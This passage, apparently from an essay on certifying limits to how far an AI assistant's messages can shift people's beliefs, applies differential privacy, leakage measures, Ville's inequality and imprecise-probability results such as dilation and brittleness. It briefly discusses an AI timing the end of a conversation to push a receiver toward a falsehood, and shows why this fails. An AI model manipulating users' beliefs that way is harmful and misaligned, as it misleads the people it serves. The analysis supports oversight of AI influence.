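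Privacy researchers have studied this mathematics for two decades, for nearly the opposite purpose. They want to publish statistics from a confidential dataset without letting an observer learn much about any one person in it. The dataset corresponds to the state of the world, the published statistic to the message, and the observer to the receiver. None of the privacy papers below is about persuasion, so applying their results to an AI's messages is new, although it needs little new mathematics.

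The standard definition is **differential privacy**. A publishing method is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. This factor caps the likelihood ratio, so it corresponds to L. For example, an ε of log 3 means an L of 3.

In *General Inferential Limits Under Differential and Pufferfish Privacy*, Bailie and Gong (2024) show that the definition is equivalent to requiring the distributions of published results to lie in certain sets of probabilities, called intervals of measures, around one another. These intervals have the same kind of floors and ceilings as DeRobertis and Hartigan's, but they apply to messages instead of priors. Bailie and Gong explain that a contamination class wouldn't be enough because it can contain distributions that make a result impossible, and an observer who saw that result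 could then rule out a dataset completely.

They also prove a limit that doesn't involve priors. Suppose somebody uses a message to test one state against another, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. Their chance of correctly detecting the second state is then at most 5% × L, or 15% when L is 3.

*Prior-itizing Privacy* (Kazan and Reiter, 2023) uses the ratio of posterior to prior to help agencies choose ε. An agency first decides how large a ratio it will tolerate at each prior. It might accept a tenfold increase for an observer whose prior is 0.001 but only a factor of 1.2 for one whose prior is 0.4. It then converts each limit into an ε and uses the smallest. A verifier could set limits on belief change in the same way, so it wouldn't have to use one δ for receivers with very different priors.

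The choice of ε matters because the values used in practice vary widely. Kazan and Reiter contrast early advice of 0.01 to log 3 with 8.6 for the OnTheMap employment data, 14 for a version of Apple's iOS and the equivalent of 17.14 for the 2020 US census redistricting data. An ε of 8.6 means an L of about 5,400, which allows a shift of up to 0.97. The guarantee alone therefore rules out very little, although these are worst cases and the real change in an observer's belief may be far smaller.

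Ordinary differential privacy is designed to protect one person, so it only compares datasets that differ in one record. Limiting influence can require comparing inputs that differ in many. Suppose an AI's answers depend on 20 facts, and changing any one of them changes the probability of an answer by a factor of at most 1.1. A receiver who believes that the facts are all true or all false together is comparing two states that differ in all 20, and the probability of an answer can differ between those states by a factor of up to 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. Kazan and Reiter rule this out by assuming that one person's data tells the observer nothing about anyone else's. A verifier of beliefs usually can't assume that, because people's opinions tend to be correlated. The right comparison is with **local differential privacy**, which applies the limit to every pair of possible inputs.

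### Pointwise maximal leakage

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, measure the change in belief itself. For a message m, a prior π and states s, they define

leakage of m = log of the largest value of π(s | m)/π(s) over all states s

They prove that this is also the logarithm of the largest factor by which the message can improve an observer's chance of guessing any feature of the secret. The measure applies to each message separately because an average can hide a revealing message. Their example has three equally likely secrets and two methods of publishing. The first method names the true secret two-thirds of the time, so every message doubles the probability of the secret it names. The second has two messages that reveal no more than that and a third, sent a sixth of the time, that identifies the secret with certainty. An older measure that averages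 over messages gives both methods the same score.

*Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) extended the definition to sets of priors. A policy satisfies **(ε, P)-PML** if the leakage of every message is at most ε for every prior in the set P. The guarantee on AI influence has the same structure, with Γ in place of P and a difference in place of a ratio.

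If P contains every prior that gives each state some probability, the worst leakage is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio between any two states. This follows from Bayes' rule, because π(s | m)/π(s) equals P(m | s)/P(m), and P(m) approaches its minimum as the prior concentrates on the state where the message is least probable. Priors in P can approach the largest ratio but never reach it.

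These extreme priors produce only small shifts. If a receiver gives the supplement a 1% chance of working and hears "try it" from the original assistant, the probability rises to 2.9%, which is nearly triple but a shift of only 0.02. The worst receiver therefore depends on whether the certificate limits the ratio or the shift.

*Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2025) proved that leakage is a convex function of the prior, so if the set of priors has finitely many corners, checking them is enough to find the largest leakage. Checking the corners isn't enough for the shift, which can be largest in the middle of the set.

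They also worked out the best policy for two states when the prior is only roughly known. Suppose no message may raise the probability of either state by a factor of more than 1.5. The best policy that meets this limit for every prior is randomised response, an old survey technique in which the respondent gives the true answer with a fixed probability, here 60%, and the opposite answer otherwise. If every receiver's prior is between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of a true answer rises to 69% under their formula. Knowing roughly what the prior is helps more here than it did for the migraine assistant's shift bound, because it excludes the extreme priors that make the ratio large.

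A bound on leakage limits how much a message can raise a state's probability, but not how much it can lower it. Suppose two states are equally likely and a message is impossible in one of them. The message only doubles the probability of the other state, but it reduces the probability of the first to zero. In *Information Density Bounds for Privacy*, Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues (2024) introduced a second measure, pointwise maximal cost, for the largest factor by which a message lowers the probability of any state, which is infinite in this example. They showed that a policy is locally differentially private if and only if both measures are bounded. With finitely many states, bounding either measure for all priors is enough for local differential privacy, but a verifier with a smaller Γ who worries about people losing true beliefs should check the second measure too.

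### The 2026 bounds

Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, asked how much an observer can learn about whether a particular person is in a dataset. They assumed the worst case, an observer who already knows everybody else in it. If the observer's prior is p, then

1/[p + (1 − p)e^ε] ≤ posterior/prior ≤ 1/[p + (1 − p)e^(−ε)]

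With an ε of log 3 and a prior of 0.2, the ratio is between 0.38 and 2.14, so the posterior is between 0.08 and 0.43. The sceptic in the migraine example reached the top of that range after receiving "try it", because the ratio's upper limit comes from Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of e^ε. Multiplying that limit by the prior p and subtracting p gives the shift formula again. Whatever the observer's prior, the ratio is between e^(−ε) and e^ε.

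The paper's more novel bounds can fail. A common way to protect data is to add normally distributed noise, but this puts no finite cap on how much more probable an extreme result can be under one dataset than another. The bounds therefore hold except on a "bad region" of results. Sørensen and colleagues derived an upper limit on the probability of a result falling there, then simulated datasets of 90 people drawn from a population of 100. The limit was about 1.5%, but the bounds failed around a hundred times less often in the simulations.

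For a chatbot, a similar relaxation would replace "every message" with "every message outside a set that the AI rarely sends". This seems much more realistic, since nobody can list everything a chatbot might say. But each alternative state can have its own such set. If there are a thousand alternatives and each set has a probability of 0.1%, adding the probabilities gives 100%, and the certificate rules out nothing unless the verifier can show that the sets overlap.

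### Telling the truth outright

Suppose an assistant knows whether the supplement works and always reports the truth. It replies "it works" with probability 1 if the supplement works and 0 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 1/0, so no finite L bounds it. A receiver who gave the supplement a one in a thousand chance of working becomes certain after this reply, and no δ below 1 can hold for every prior.

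The same goes for an assistant that always states the opposite of the truth, provided the receiver knows its policy and so can reverse the answer. More generally, Saeidian and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that the worst leakage over all priors is infinite whenever a message is possible in one state and impossible in another. A policy with no randomness therefore breaks every prior-free bound unless it gives the same reply whatever the truth is.

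The randomness can also come from noise in the evidence, because the policy describes how messages depend on the state of the world, including that noise. For example, an assistant might faithfully report the result of one clinical trial that succeeds 80% of the time if the supplement works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. A reported success has a likelihood ratio of 16, which allows a shift of up to 0.6. A verifier could certify this assistant for every prior, but only with a δ of at least 0.6.

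The other option is to exclude some priors from the set. One question in the 2023 paper is whether a database contains more than a given number of women. Suppose the database has 1,000 entries, the number is 100, and every observer thinks each entry has a 30% to 70% chance of being a woman's. The observers are then practically certain that the answer is yes, so they learn almost nothing from a truthful "yes". They would be astonished by a truthful "no", which they give a tiny probability. The certificate could allow for that probability, but it would then no longer cover every message.

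### How often a falsehood can gain

A cap on the likelihood ratio limits movement in both directions. Another result limits only movement towards falsehood, and it needs neither a prior nor a cap. Let T be the true state and F a particular false one. If the receiver knows the policy, then however long the conversation lasts,

P(the odds of F against T ever rise by a factor of k or more) ≤ 1/k

The proof starts with a single message. It multiplies the odds of F against T by P(m | F)/P(m | T), and the AI sends it with probability P(m | T), because T is true. The average multiplier is the sum over all messages of

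P(m | T) × P(m | F)/P(m | T)

P(m | T) cancels, leaving the sum of P(m | F), which is 1, or less if some messages are possible under F but not under T. For example, if the supplement is useless, the original assistant replies "try it" 20% of the time, which triples the odds that it works, and "don't bother" 80% of the time, which halves them. The average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

The total multiplier after any number of messages therefore has an average of at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 1/k chance of being k or more, because a larger chance would by itself push the average above 1. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) describes the multiplier as a gambler's wealth in a fair game. A gambler who starts such a game with £1 has at most a one in nine chance of reaching £9.

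The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the limit applies to the whole sequence, not just to one moment chosen in advance. This matters because an AI that can decide when to stop talking might plan to end the conversation as soon as the receiver leans towards the falsehood. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the relevant theorem, which puts no restriction on the stopping rule, so this plan can't get the AI past the limit. The limit does depend on the policy staying as the receiver understands it. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) points out that Ville's inequality allows someone to keep going but not to change the probabilities of later observations. A company that quietly updated its assistant halfway through a conversation would therefore break the guarantee.

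In his book *Statistical Evidence*, the statistician Richard Royall proved the version for a single moment, according to Pruss (2012). Pruss uses it to show that a Bayesian with correct likelihoods can't be sure to converge on a falsehood, however uninformative the evidence becomes.

Some policies reach the limit exactly. If an assistant always replies "try it" when a supplement works, and one time in nine when it doesn't, a useless supplement's odds of working rise ninefold with probability 1/9. Usually the probability is lower. For the original migraine assistant, if each reply draws on fresh evidence, the chance that a useless supplement's odds ever rise ninefold is a little under 9%, compared with a limit of 11%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains one reason for the gap, which is overshoot. The odds often jump past a ninefold rise to 13.5 times their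 starting value or more, and larger jumps have to be rarer to keep the average factor at 1. The probability is lower still when a large amount of evidence is examined only once. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) gives a maximum of Φ(−√(2 ln k)) for a factor of k, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a factor of 9, this is about 2%.

An assistant that always tells the truth satisfies this guarantee, since it never raises the odds of a falsehood. Moderately informative evidence can also favour the truth fairly quickly. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) simulated 500 sequences of yes-or-no observations in which "yes" had a probability of 0.65. The odds of the true value against a false value of 0.5 rose twentyfold within 200 observations in 97% of the sequences, typically after about 50.

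### When the 1/k limit fails

F must be a hypothesis the receiver had before the conversation. A receiver who listens first and then picks the explanation that best fits what they heard can find strong apparent support for something false. In the same simulation, a ratio whose alternative hypothesis was fitted to the data afterwards drifted upwards in violation of Ville's inequality.

T must also be a single state. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) shows that when a hypothesis covers several states and one of them is true, the limit holds only on average over the prior within that hypothesis, and can fail for particular states. Suppose the supplement in the three-state example helps mildly. The receiver updates correctly but has the unusual opinion that if the supplement works at all, the effect is almost certainly strong. The assistant says "don't bother" half the time,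 and each time the receiver's odds of "useless" against "works" rise almost eightfold. If T were a single state, a rise that large could happen at most about one time in eight.

Finally, the receiver has to know the policy. Kazan and Reiter make the same assumption about their observers, who know how the agency adds noise. This assumption is reasonable for a statistical agency that publishes its methods, but much less so for a chatbot. A later section examines simulated long conversations in which the receiver gets the policy wrong.

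### Many messages

Each message multiplies the odds, so a cap of L per message becomes a cap of Lⁿ after n messages. With a cap of 1.5 per message, the largest possible changes are as follows.

| Messages | Largest factor on the odds | Largest shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 58 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 0.97 |

Ten messages that each seem harmless can move a receiver's probability from 0.12 to 0.88. To keep the total shift within 0.1, the verifier would have to limit each message to a ratio of about 1.04, at which a message conveys almost no information. Privacy researchers have the same problem. Saeidian and colleagues' 2022 paper cites a finding that Apple used a small ε for each piece of data it collected, but that the total ε could reach 16 per day.

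The cap has to hold for each message given everything that came before it. An assistant could toss a coin, report the result, and then send "same" or "different", where "heads, same" and "tails, different" mean the supplement works and the other two combinations mean it doesn't. Each message on its own has a likelihood ratio of 1, but together they reveal the answer with certainty. A verifier who tested each message out of context would miss this.

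Multiplying the limits can also fail when they hold only for a particular set of priors. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) discusses Pufferfish privacy, which limits the change in an attacker's odds to a factor of e^ε for every prior in a chosen set. Even if two methods each satisfy this limit, using both may not satisfy the combined limit. This can happen with the three-state supplement. For a receiver who thinks a mild effect is three times as likely as a strong one, the first "try it" triples the odds that the supplement works. It also makes a strong effect more likely relative to a mild one, which moves the receiver's beliefs outside the set that the verifier checked. A second "try it", based on fresh evidence, then multiplies the odds by 3.25, so the total is 9.75 instead of the 9 expected from multiplying the limits.

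A cap between every pair of states avoids this problem, because each posterior becomes the prior for the next message and the cap holds for every prior. This may be the strongest practical argument for prior-free bounds, given how many messages people exchange with chatbots. The worst case behind the Lⁿ limit should also be rare. Reaching a factor of 58 takes ten messages in a row at the maximum ratio in the same direction. If the hypothesis is a single false state and the receiver knows the policy, Ville's inequality limits the chance of reaching that factor to one in 58. For an assistant that is right 60% of the time in either state, with independent replies, the chance is about one in 10,000.

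## When a wide set of priors makes the guarantee empty

A cap on the likelihood ratio limits how far any receiver's belief can shift, but a level bound also depends on the receivers' priors, so it weakens as the verifier adds priors to Γ. The table shows this for the more accurate migraine assistant, whose reply "try it" has a likelihood ratio of 9.

| Priors in Γ | Posteriors after "try it" | Largest shift |
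| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.69 to 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 |

With the narrowest set, the verifier can certify that nobody ends above 92% confidence. With priors from 0.01 to 0.99, the lowest limit it can certify is 99.9%. If the set includes every prior, the level bound is empty because it excludes no outcome. The shift bound stops growing once Γ contains the worst prior, which is 0.25 for this message. But it also becomes empty if the likelihood ratio has no cap, because the largest shift then approaches 1.

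Making the assistant less informative can't bring a level bound below the highest prior in Γ, because a receiver who holds that prior expects no change on average. In a related result, Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023) proved in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities* that if every prior in a set is updated by Bayes' rule, no experiment with finitely many outcomes narrows the range of an event's probability under every outcome.

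### A set that contains every prior

Philosophers call the pattern in the last row of the table belief inertia. A prior of 0 stays at 0 and a prior of 1 stays at 1. The posterior rises continuously with the prior, so some prior in the set produces each value in between. Stronger evidence doesn't narrow this range. If a message has a likelihood ratio of a million, a receiver who started with odds of 1 to 99 million ends at only 1%. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, proved this for any event whose probability ranges from 0 to 1 across the set, provided that every prior gives the message at least some minimum probability.

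The proviso excludes messages that are impossible in some states, such as a truthful "it works". Such messages can narrow a vacuous range, but they also violate every prior-free bound on how far a message can shift beliefs.

When a vacuous set describes a population of receivers, individual receivers can still learn from a message. Someone who starts at 0.5 moves to 0.9 after "try it". The range stays the same only because people who started lower take the places of those who moved up.

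Belief inertia is a more serious problem for a person whose belief is the whole interval, because ordinary evidence would never give them an opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses. Walley thought that a trivial result was appropriate for a trivial state of uncertainty. Susanna Rinard argued that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal is to discard the priors that made the evidence extremely improbable. That might suit one person revising their opinions, but a verifier who did it would discard the receivers whom the message surprised most, and the certificate has to cover them too.

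### Nearly vacuous sets

Walley also observed that priors "close to vacuous" can lead to reasonable posteriors. Suppose Γ runs from 0.01 to 0.99 and the assistant replies "try it" four times, each time on fresh evidence. The replies multiply the odds by 9⁴, or 6,561, so the lowest posterior is 0.985. This bound holds only if no receiver starts below 0.01. A receiver who started at one in a million would still be below 1%.

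Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model does something similar for repeated observations. Suppose the assistant truthfully reports, one user at a time, whether the supplement prevented that user's migraines, and the receiver wants to know the probability that it will help the next user. Each receiver in the set reasons as if they had already seen s users, of whom the supplement helped a fraction t. The number s is the same for everyone, but t can be anything between 0 and 1. After n reports, k of them successes,

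posterior probability = (k + st) / (n + s)

Before the assistant reports any results, this ranges from 0 to 1. With s = 2, the range is 0.58 to 0.75 after the assistant reports 7 successes in 10, and 0.69 to 0.71 after it reports 70 in 100.

The model assumes that the reports all reflect one unchanging success rate and that every receiver's earlier opinion carries the same weight as a small, fixed number of reports. The set therefore allows any opinion about the next user, as long as it isn't firmly held. It excludes, for example, a receiver who has read about a trial in which 100 of 1,000 patients improved, because their estimate would move only from 0.10 to 0.106 after 7 successes in 10 reports.

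This limits the model's use for a certificate. A receiver with t near 0 who hears of one success shifts by nearly 1/(1 + s). When s is 2, that is a third, and ten successes in a row shift them by about 0.83. Lowering s makes the posteriors agree sooner, but only by making every receiver easier to influence. The level bound is still empty too, because a certificate has to cover every possible run of reports, and after ten successes a receiver with t near 1 is still almost certain. The model is more useful for judging a conversation that has already happened.

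### Dilation

The sets so far have covered a range of opinions about the hypothesis, but a certificate can fail even when everyone agrees about it. Suppose every receiver gives the supplement exactly a 0.5 chance of working. A magazine has reviewed it, but every receiver thinks the magazine's reviews carry no information about whether the supplement works. Some receivers remember a positive review, some remember a negative one, and others never saw it. The assistant knows whether the supplement works and whether the review was positive, and it replies either "the magazine got it right" or "the magazine got it wrong".

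Let x be the probability that a receiver gives to the review having been positive. The magazine got it right if the supplement works and the review was positive, which has a probability of x/2, or if the supplement is useless and the review was negative, which has a probability of (1 − x)/2. Bayes' rule then gives

P(works | "right") = (x/2) / [x/2 + (1 − x)/2] = x

A receiver who is sure that the review was positive becomes certain that the supplement works, and one who is sure that it was negative becomes certain that the supplement is useless. A receiver with no idea doesn't change their mind. The posteriors cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. The other reply, "the magazine got it wrong", gives a posterior of 1 − x, which covers the same interval. Statisticians call it **dilation** when the range of probabilities for an event widens whatever message arrives.

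A verifier who treated the review as a coin toss would find that both replies have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would certify that nobody's belief can change, even though some receivers' beliefs shift by 0.5. Γ therefore has to cover receivers' beliefs about anything that affects how they interpret a message, not just about the hypothesis. For a chatbot, this could include what a receiver's doctor told them last week.

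The prior-free approach can handle dilation if the verifier counts the review as part of the state. Each reply is then possible in two of the four states and impossible in the other two, so the likelihood ratio has no finite cap and the verifier can see the problem. If the assistant gave the correct reply only 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio between any two states would be at most 9. The posterior after "right" would be 0.1 + 0.8x, so the largest shift would be 0.4, within the prior-free limit of 0.5.

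The philosopher Roger White took dilation as a sign that sets of probabilities are a poor model of rational belief. He would say that the assistant's reply seems irrelevant to someone who knows nothing about the review. And someone who knows that their belief will become the whole interval whatever they hear should arguably hold that belief already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the message is irrelevant only to someone who gives the other fact a probability of exactly one half. It adds that if people with exact but different opinions about that fact began by agreeing about the hypothesis, they would end up disagreeing without anyone having been unreasonable. A verifier protecting a population is in this situation, and dilation then just means that the message has led people who used to agree about the hypothesis to disagree.

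### When dilation can happen

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman worked out the main conditions for dilation in 1993. For a message to dilate a hypothesis when the set of priors is closed and convex, the message must be irrelevant to the hypothesis under at least one prior in the set. Under dilation, some receiver's posterior must be above the highest prior, so that receiver thinks the message supports the hypothesis. Another's must be below the lowest prior, so they think it counts against the hypothesis. If we gradually shift the mixture from one receiver's prior to the other's, we must at some point reach a prior for which the message makes no difference.

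There is also a sufficient condition for dilation, which is easiest to state when there are two possible messages. Dilation occurs if the receivers with the highest prior disagree about which message supports the hypothesis, and so do the receivers with the lowest. Whichever message arrives, someone with the highest prior then raises their probability and someone with the lowest prior lowers theirs. In the magazine example, everyone has the same prior, and they disagree because they remember different reviews. A verifier can rule out dilation by showing that all receivers in Γ agree about whether each message supports the hypothesis or counts against it.

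In *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test*, Obradović and Ziegler (2026) found the exact condition under which a medical test causes dilation. A doctor starts with one probability that the patient is ill, but is unsure of the test's sensitivity (the share of ill people who test positive) and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative). If these two add up to 1, ill and healthy people are equally likely to test positive, so the result is uninformative. The test causes dilation if and only if the possible pairs of sensitivity and specificity include one that adds up to 1 and one that doesn't.

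This can happen because researchers usually evaluate a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes. Obradović and Ziegler's main example is an influential 2020 study that recommended chest CT scans for detecting COVID-19. Measured against PCR tests, the scans had a sensitivity of 96.5% but a specificity of only 25.6%. If PCR never gives a false positive but misses 10% of cases, Obradović and Ziegler's formulas can be applied to the study's figures. A patient with a 0.5 probability of being ill would then have a probability between 0.49 and 0.58 after a positive scan, and between 0.09 and 0.54 after a negative one, so a negative scan might be quite informative or almost uninformative. In a formal statistical test, the study's sample was also consistent with dilation.

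They also constructed a test that dilates even though it meets the 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity that the World Health Organization required of rapid COVID-19 tests. This example is less convincing because its figures imply that about 98% of the people in the study were ill.

A larger study can remove dilation caused by a small sample, but not dilation caused by grading the test against an imperfect reference. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) had already shown that in some robust Bayesian models, dilation still occurs as the amount of data grows without limit.

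Obradović and Ziegler proved that a doctor who judges each treatment by its worst case never does better by updating on a dilating test than by ignoring the result, and does worse for at least one result. They cite a laboratory experiment by Shishkin and Ortoleva in which people's behaviour was consistent with ignoring such information. A receiver who ignores a dilating message can't break a shift bound, but a verifier would need good evidence before relying on people to ignore such messages.

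### Other ways of updating a set

Dilation results from updating each prior separately, so some theorists have proposed other rules. The best known is Dempster's rule. For a hypothesis H and a message m, prior-by-prior updating and Dempster's rule define the largest posterior as follows.

Prior by prior: the maximum of [P(H and m) / P(m)]

Dempster's rule: [the maximum of P(H and m)] / [the maximum of P(m)]

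The prior-by-prior rule uses the same prior in the numerator and the denominator, whereas Dempster's rule can use two different ones. Suppose the verifier in the magazine example can't even assume that receivers consider the reviews worthless. Γ then contains every prior that gives the supplement a 0.5 chance of working, however the receiver thinks the review relates to the truth. The largest probability of "works and right" is 0.5 and the largest probability of "right" is 1, so Dempster's rule gives an upper limit of 0.5. The same calculation for "useless" gives a lower limit of 0.5. The rule therefore implies that nobody's belief changes, and the dilation has disappeared. (With the original Γ it would remain, because every prior there gives "right" a probability of 0.5.)

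But the people who remember the review still become certain, so a certificate based on Dempster's rule would be false for them. Gong and Meng proved that updating prior by prior always gives an interval at least as wide as the one from Dempster's rule or from a third rule, the Geometric rule. The Geometric rule uses minima to define the smallest posterior, just as Dempster's rule uses maxima to define the largest. In their example of an opinion poll with missing answers, a candidate's support is between 30% and 70%. Conditioning on which party a voter identifies with changes the range to 17% to 83% prior by prior, 29% to 71% under Dempster's rule and 33% to 67% under the Geometric rule.

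The narrower rules can also give incoherent answers. In an old puzzle, three prisoners know that one of them, picked at random, has a pardon. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully names B. If C has the pardon, the guard had to name B. If A has it, the guard could have named either B or C, and chose B with a probability d that A doesn't know. A's chance of survival is then d/(1 + d), which can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

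Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 whether the guard names B or C. A's chance would therefore always rise from 1/3 to 1/2, which contradicts the principle that posteriors average out to the prior. Someone who bet according to these numbers would be certain to lose money. The Geometric rule has the opposite fault of always reducing A's chance to 0. Gong and Meng explain that when the guard names B, Dempster's rule implicitly assumes he would always name B if he had a choice. When he names C, the rule assumes he would always name C, which can't also be true of the same guard.

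Updating prior by prior also uses different habits of the guard for different limits, which Gong and Meng call a form of overfitting. If d is 1, a prisoner's chance rises to 1/2 when the guard names B but falls to 0 when the guard names C, and no value of d raises it in both cases. This doesn't affect the certificate, because the formula covers each pair of a prior and a message separately, and every such pair is possible.

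Dempster's rule has the advantage that it can narrow a vacuous range, but none of the three rules can do this and also avoid sure loss. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, tried to deal with both inertia and dilation by assigning probabilities to the priors in the set. A verifier could do something similar by estimating how many receivers hold each prior. The verifier could then estimate how common a large change in belief is, but could no longer give a guarantee that covers every receiver.

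### Brittleness in continuous problems

Every example so far has had few states and messages. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) showed that the results can be much worse when the unknown is a distribution over a continuous scale.

They start with a case where a small error in the model causes only a small error in the posterior. A bag contains 102 coins, of which one always lands heads and the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads, so the probability that it is the one that always lands heads is about 0.91. If the "fair" coins actually land heads only 49% of the time, the correct probability is 0.93.

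Now suppose the assistant truthfully reports how much one user improved, on a scale from 0 to 1 and to many decimal places. The receiver wants to know the average improvement among all users. The unknown state is the whole distribution of improvements, and the receiver's prior is a probability distribution over all such distributions. The verifier has learned exactly what receivers believe about the first k moments (the average improvement, the average squared improvement, and so on). All the priors in Γ agree about these moments, and every receiver initially expects an average of 0.5.

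Owhadi and colleagues proved that, even so, the receivers' posterior expectations of the average cover the whole range from 0 to 1 if the reports are precise enough. This holds for any finite number of moments the verifier knows and any number of users the assistant reports on.

The theorem has two main conditions, both usually easy to meet. The known moments must allow distributions that make at least one of the reported values almost impossible. They must also leave some chance of a distribution that permits all the reported values and has an average close to the maximum. The worst prior puts nearly all its probability on distributions that almost rule out the report, and the rest on distributions that permit it and have a very high average. After updating on the report, nearly all the probability is on the high averages. A similar prior produces a very low expectation.

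How precise the reports must be is important in practice. For a single report accurate to within h, and a particular uniform prior on the moments, Owhadi and Scovel give the formula

largest posterior expectation ≥ 1 − 4e(2kh/e)^(1/(2k+1))

where e is about 2.718. With one known moment, this guarantees that some receiver's expectation exceeds 0.9 once h is about one in a million. With ten known moments, h has to be about 10⁻⁴⁴, which is far beyond any real measurement. The formula gives only a lower limit, so brittleness could set in sooner, but it doesn't show that ordinary rounded figures are dangerous.

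A second theorem is about receivers whose models of the source are almost identical. Suppose two receivers have the same beliefs about a parameter θ, which is higher when improvements tend to be larger. They also agree about how reports arise, except in a tiny interval around 0.5. The second receiver thinks reports in this interval are a billion times rarer than the first does, unless θ is at least 0.999. Before seeing a report, both expect an average improvement of about 0.5. If the assistant reports 0.5, the first receiver doesn't change their mind, but the second concludes that θ is at least 0.999 and expects an average near 1.

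The theorem says that this is possible for nearly any model and any data. However small a change one allows to the model, if the reports are precise enough, the changed models produce posteriors that cover everything the original prior considered possible. The main condition is that the original model must not give any exact value a fixed positive probability. (The size of a change here is the largest difference it makes to the probability of any event, though the theorem also holds for a more forgiving measure.)

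Finite problems avoid this because cutting such a gap requires a noticeable change. If the accurate assistant's reply probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 could each be wrong by 0.01, the likelihood ratio of "try it" would rise from 9 to at most 0.91/0.09, or about 10. But a reply with a probability of only 0.01 in some state could become impossible there after an equally small change. A chatbot is technically a finite system, but it may be closer to a continuous one for this purpose because it can word an answer in a practically unlimited number of ways, each very improbable.

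Owhadi and colleagues also ask whether limiting the probability of the data would restore robustness. Suppose that every distribution the receiver considers makes the data between 1/c and c times as probable as some reference distribution does. In their example the largest prior probability of an event is 0.5, and the largest posterior is

1 / (1 + 1/c²)

which is 0.8 when c is 2 and 0.99 when c is 10. When c is 1, beliefs can't change at all. They conclude that learning and robustness are "antagonistic" properties.

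This is the prior-free bound in another form. If all the probabilities lie between 1/c and c times a reference value, the likelihood ratio between any two distributions is at most c², so L is c². Starting from even odds, the probability can rise to at most 0.8 when c is 2 and 0.99 when c is 10. When the limit applies to each of n data points separately, c² becomes c²ⁿ, just as L becomes Lⁿ over n messages. A shift bound therefore becomes brittle when nothing caps the likelihood ratio, and a verifier who enforces a cap between every pair of states has already ruled this out.

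Owhadi and colleagues argue that worst priors always depend on the data in robust Bayesian analysis, so anyone who rejects them because they seem designed around the data must reject the whole method. This is a good argument for a certificate. A statistician with one prior, fixed in advance, would be unlucky to get the worst possible data for it, but an AI talks to millions of people, so a given message is much more likely to reach someone whom it affects unusually strongly.

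The objection that these priors are unrealistic is harder to dismiss. Owhadi and colleagues respond that the priors aren't isolated cases, and that the instability grows with the number of data points. Still, surely nobody believes that a report of 0.5000 would be a billion times rarer than one of 0.5001 unless the supplement were almost perfect. A verifier who includes only priors that a person could hold has good reason to leave such a prior out. But it is hard to write down a rule that excludes it, because knowing any finite number of moments isn't enough.

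The paper also concedes that the largest possible disagreement isn't the only measure of robustness. Another is how often two receivers' posteriors would differ by more than some amount, given the data they are likely to see. A certificate based on this measure would no longer cover every message, and it would still be sensitive to small differences between priors. For example, if a receiver's prior excludes the true distribution and everything close to it, no amount of data will lead them to the truth. But moving a tiny fraction of their belief to the true distribution and its close neighbours is enough to make them converge on it eventually.

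## What a limit on belief change costs in useful information

A cap on the likelihood ratio keeps the guarantee from becoming empty, but it also limits what the assistant can tell people. If beliefs can shift by at most ten percentage points from any prior, the cap is 1.49, as in the earlier table. An assistant that gives one of two answers and is equally reliable either way can then be right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

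### The price of ten points

Combining the cap with the definition of accuracy gives a simple formula for the best that such an assistant can do under a limit of δ:

highest accuracy = 1/2 + δ / (1 + δ²)

When δ is small, each extra percentage point of permitted shift adds about one percentage point of accuracy, but accuracy understates how much information the limit removes. If the supplement is equally likely to work or not, a truthful answer carries one bit of information, while an answer that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.03 bits. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014), in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*, showed that under a tight cap the information shrinks with the square of the cap's logarithm. Halving the permitted shift from ten points to five therefore leaves about a quarter of the information.

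The effect on decisions is just as severe. Suppose people take the supplement if they think it more likely than not to work. An answer with a likelihood ratio of 1.49 can change that decision only for people who started out between 40% and 60% confident that it works.

A cleverer policy can't recover the loss. Kairouz and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of measures of usefulness, at least one best policy uses no more messages than there are states. Under that policy, a message's probabilities in any two states are either equal or differ by exactly the cap. With two states, the best policy is the randomised response described earlier. With more states and a tight cap, it sorts the states into two groups and reports, with some noise, which group the true state is in. For example, an assistant that knows whether a supplement is useless, mildly helpful or very helpful would do best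 under a tight cap to give a yes or no answer that is sometimes wrong.

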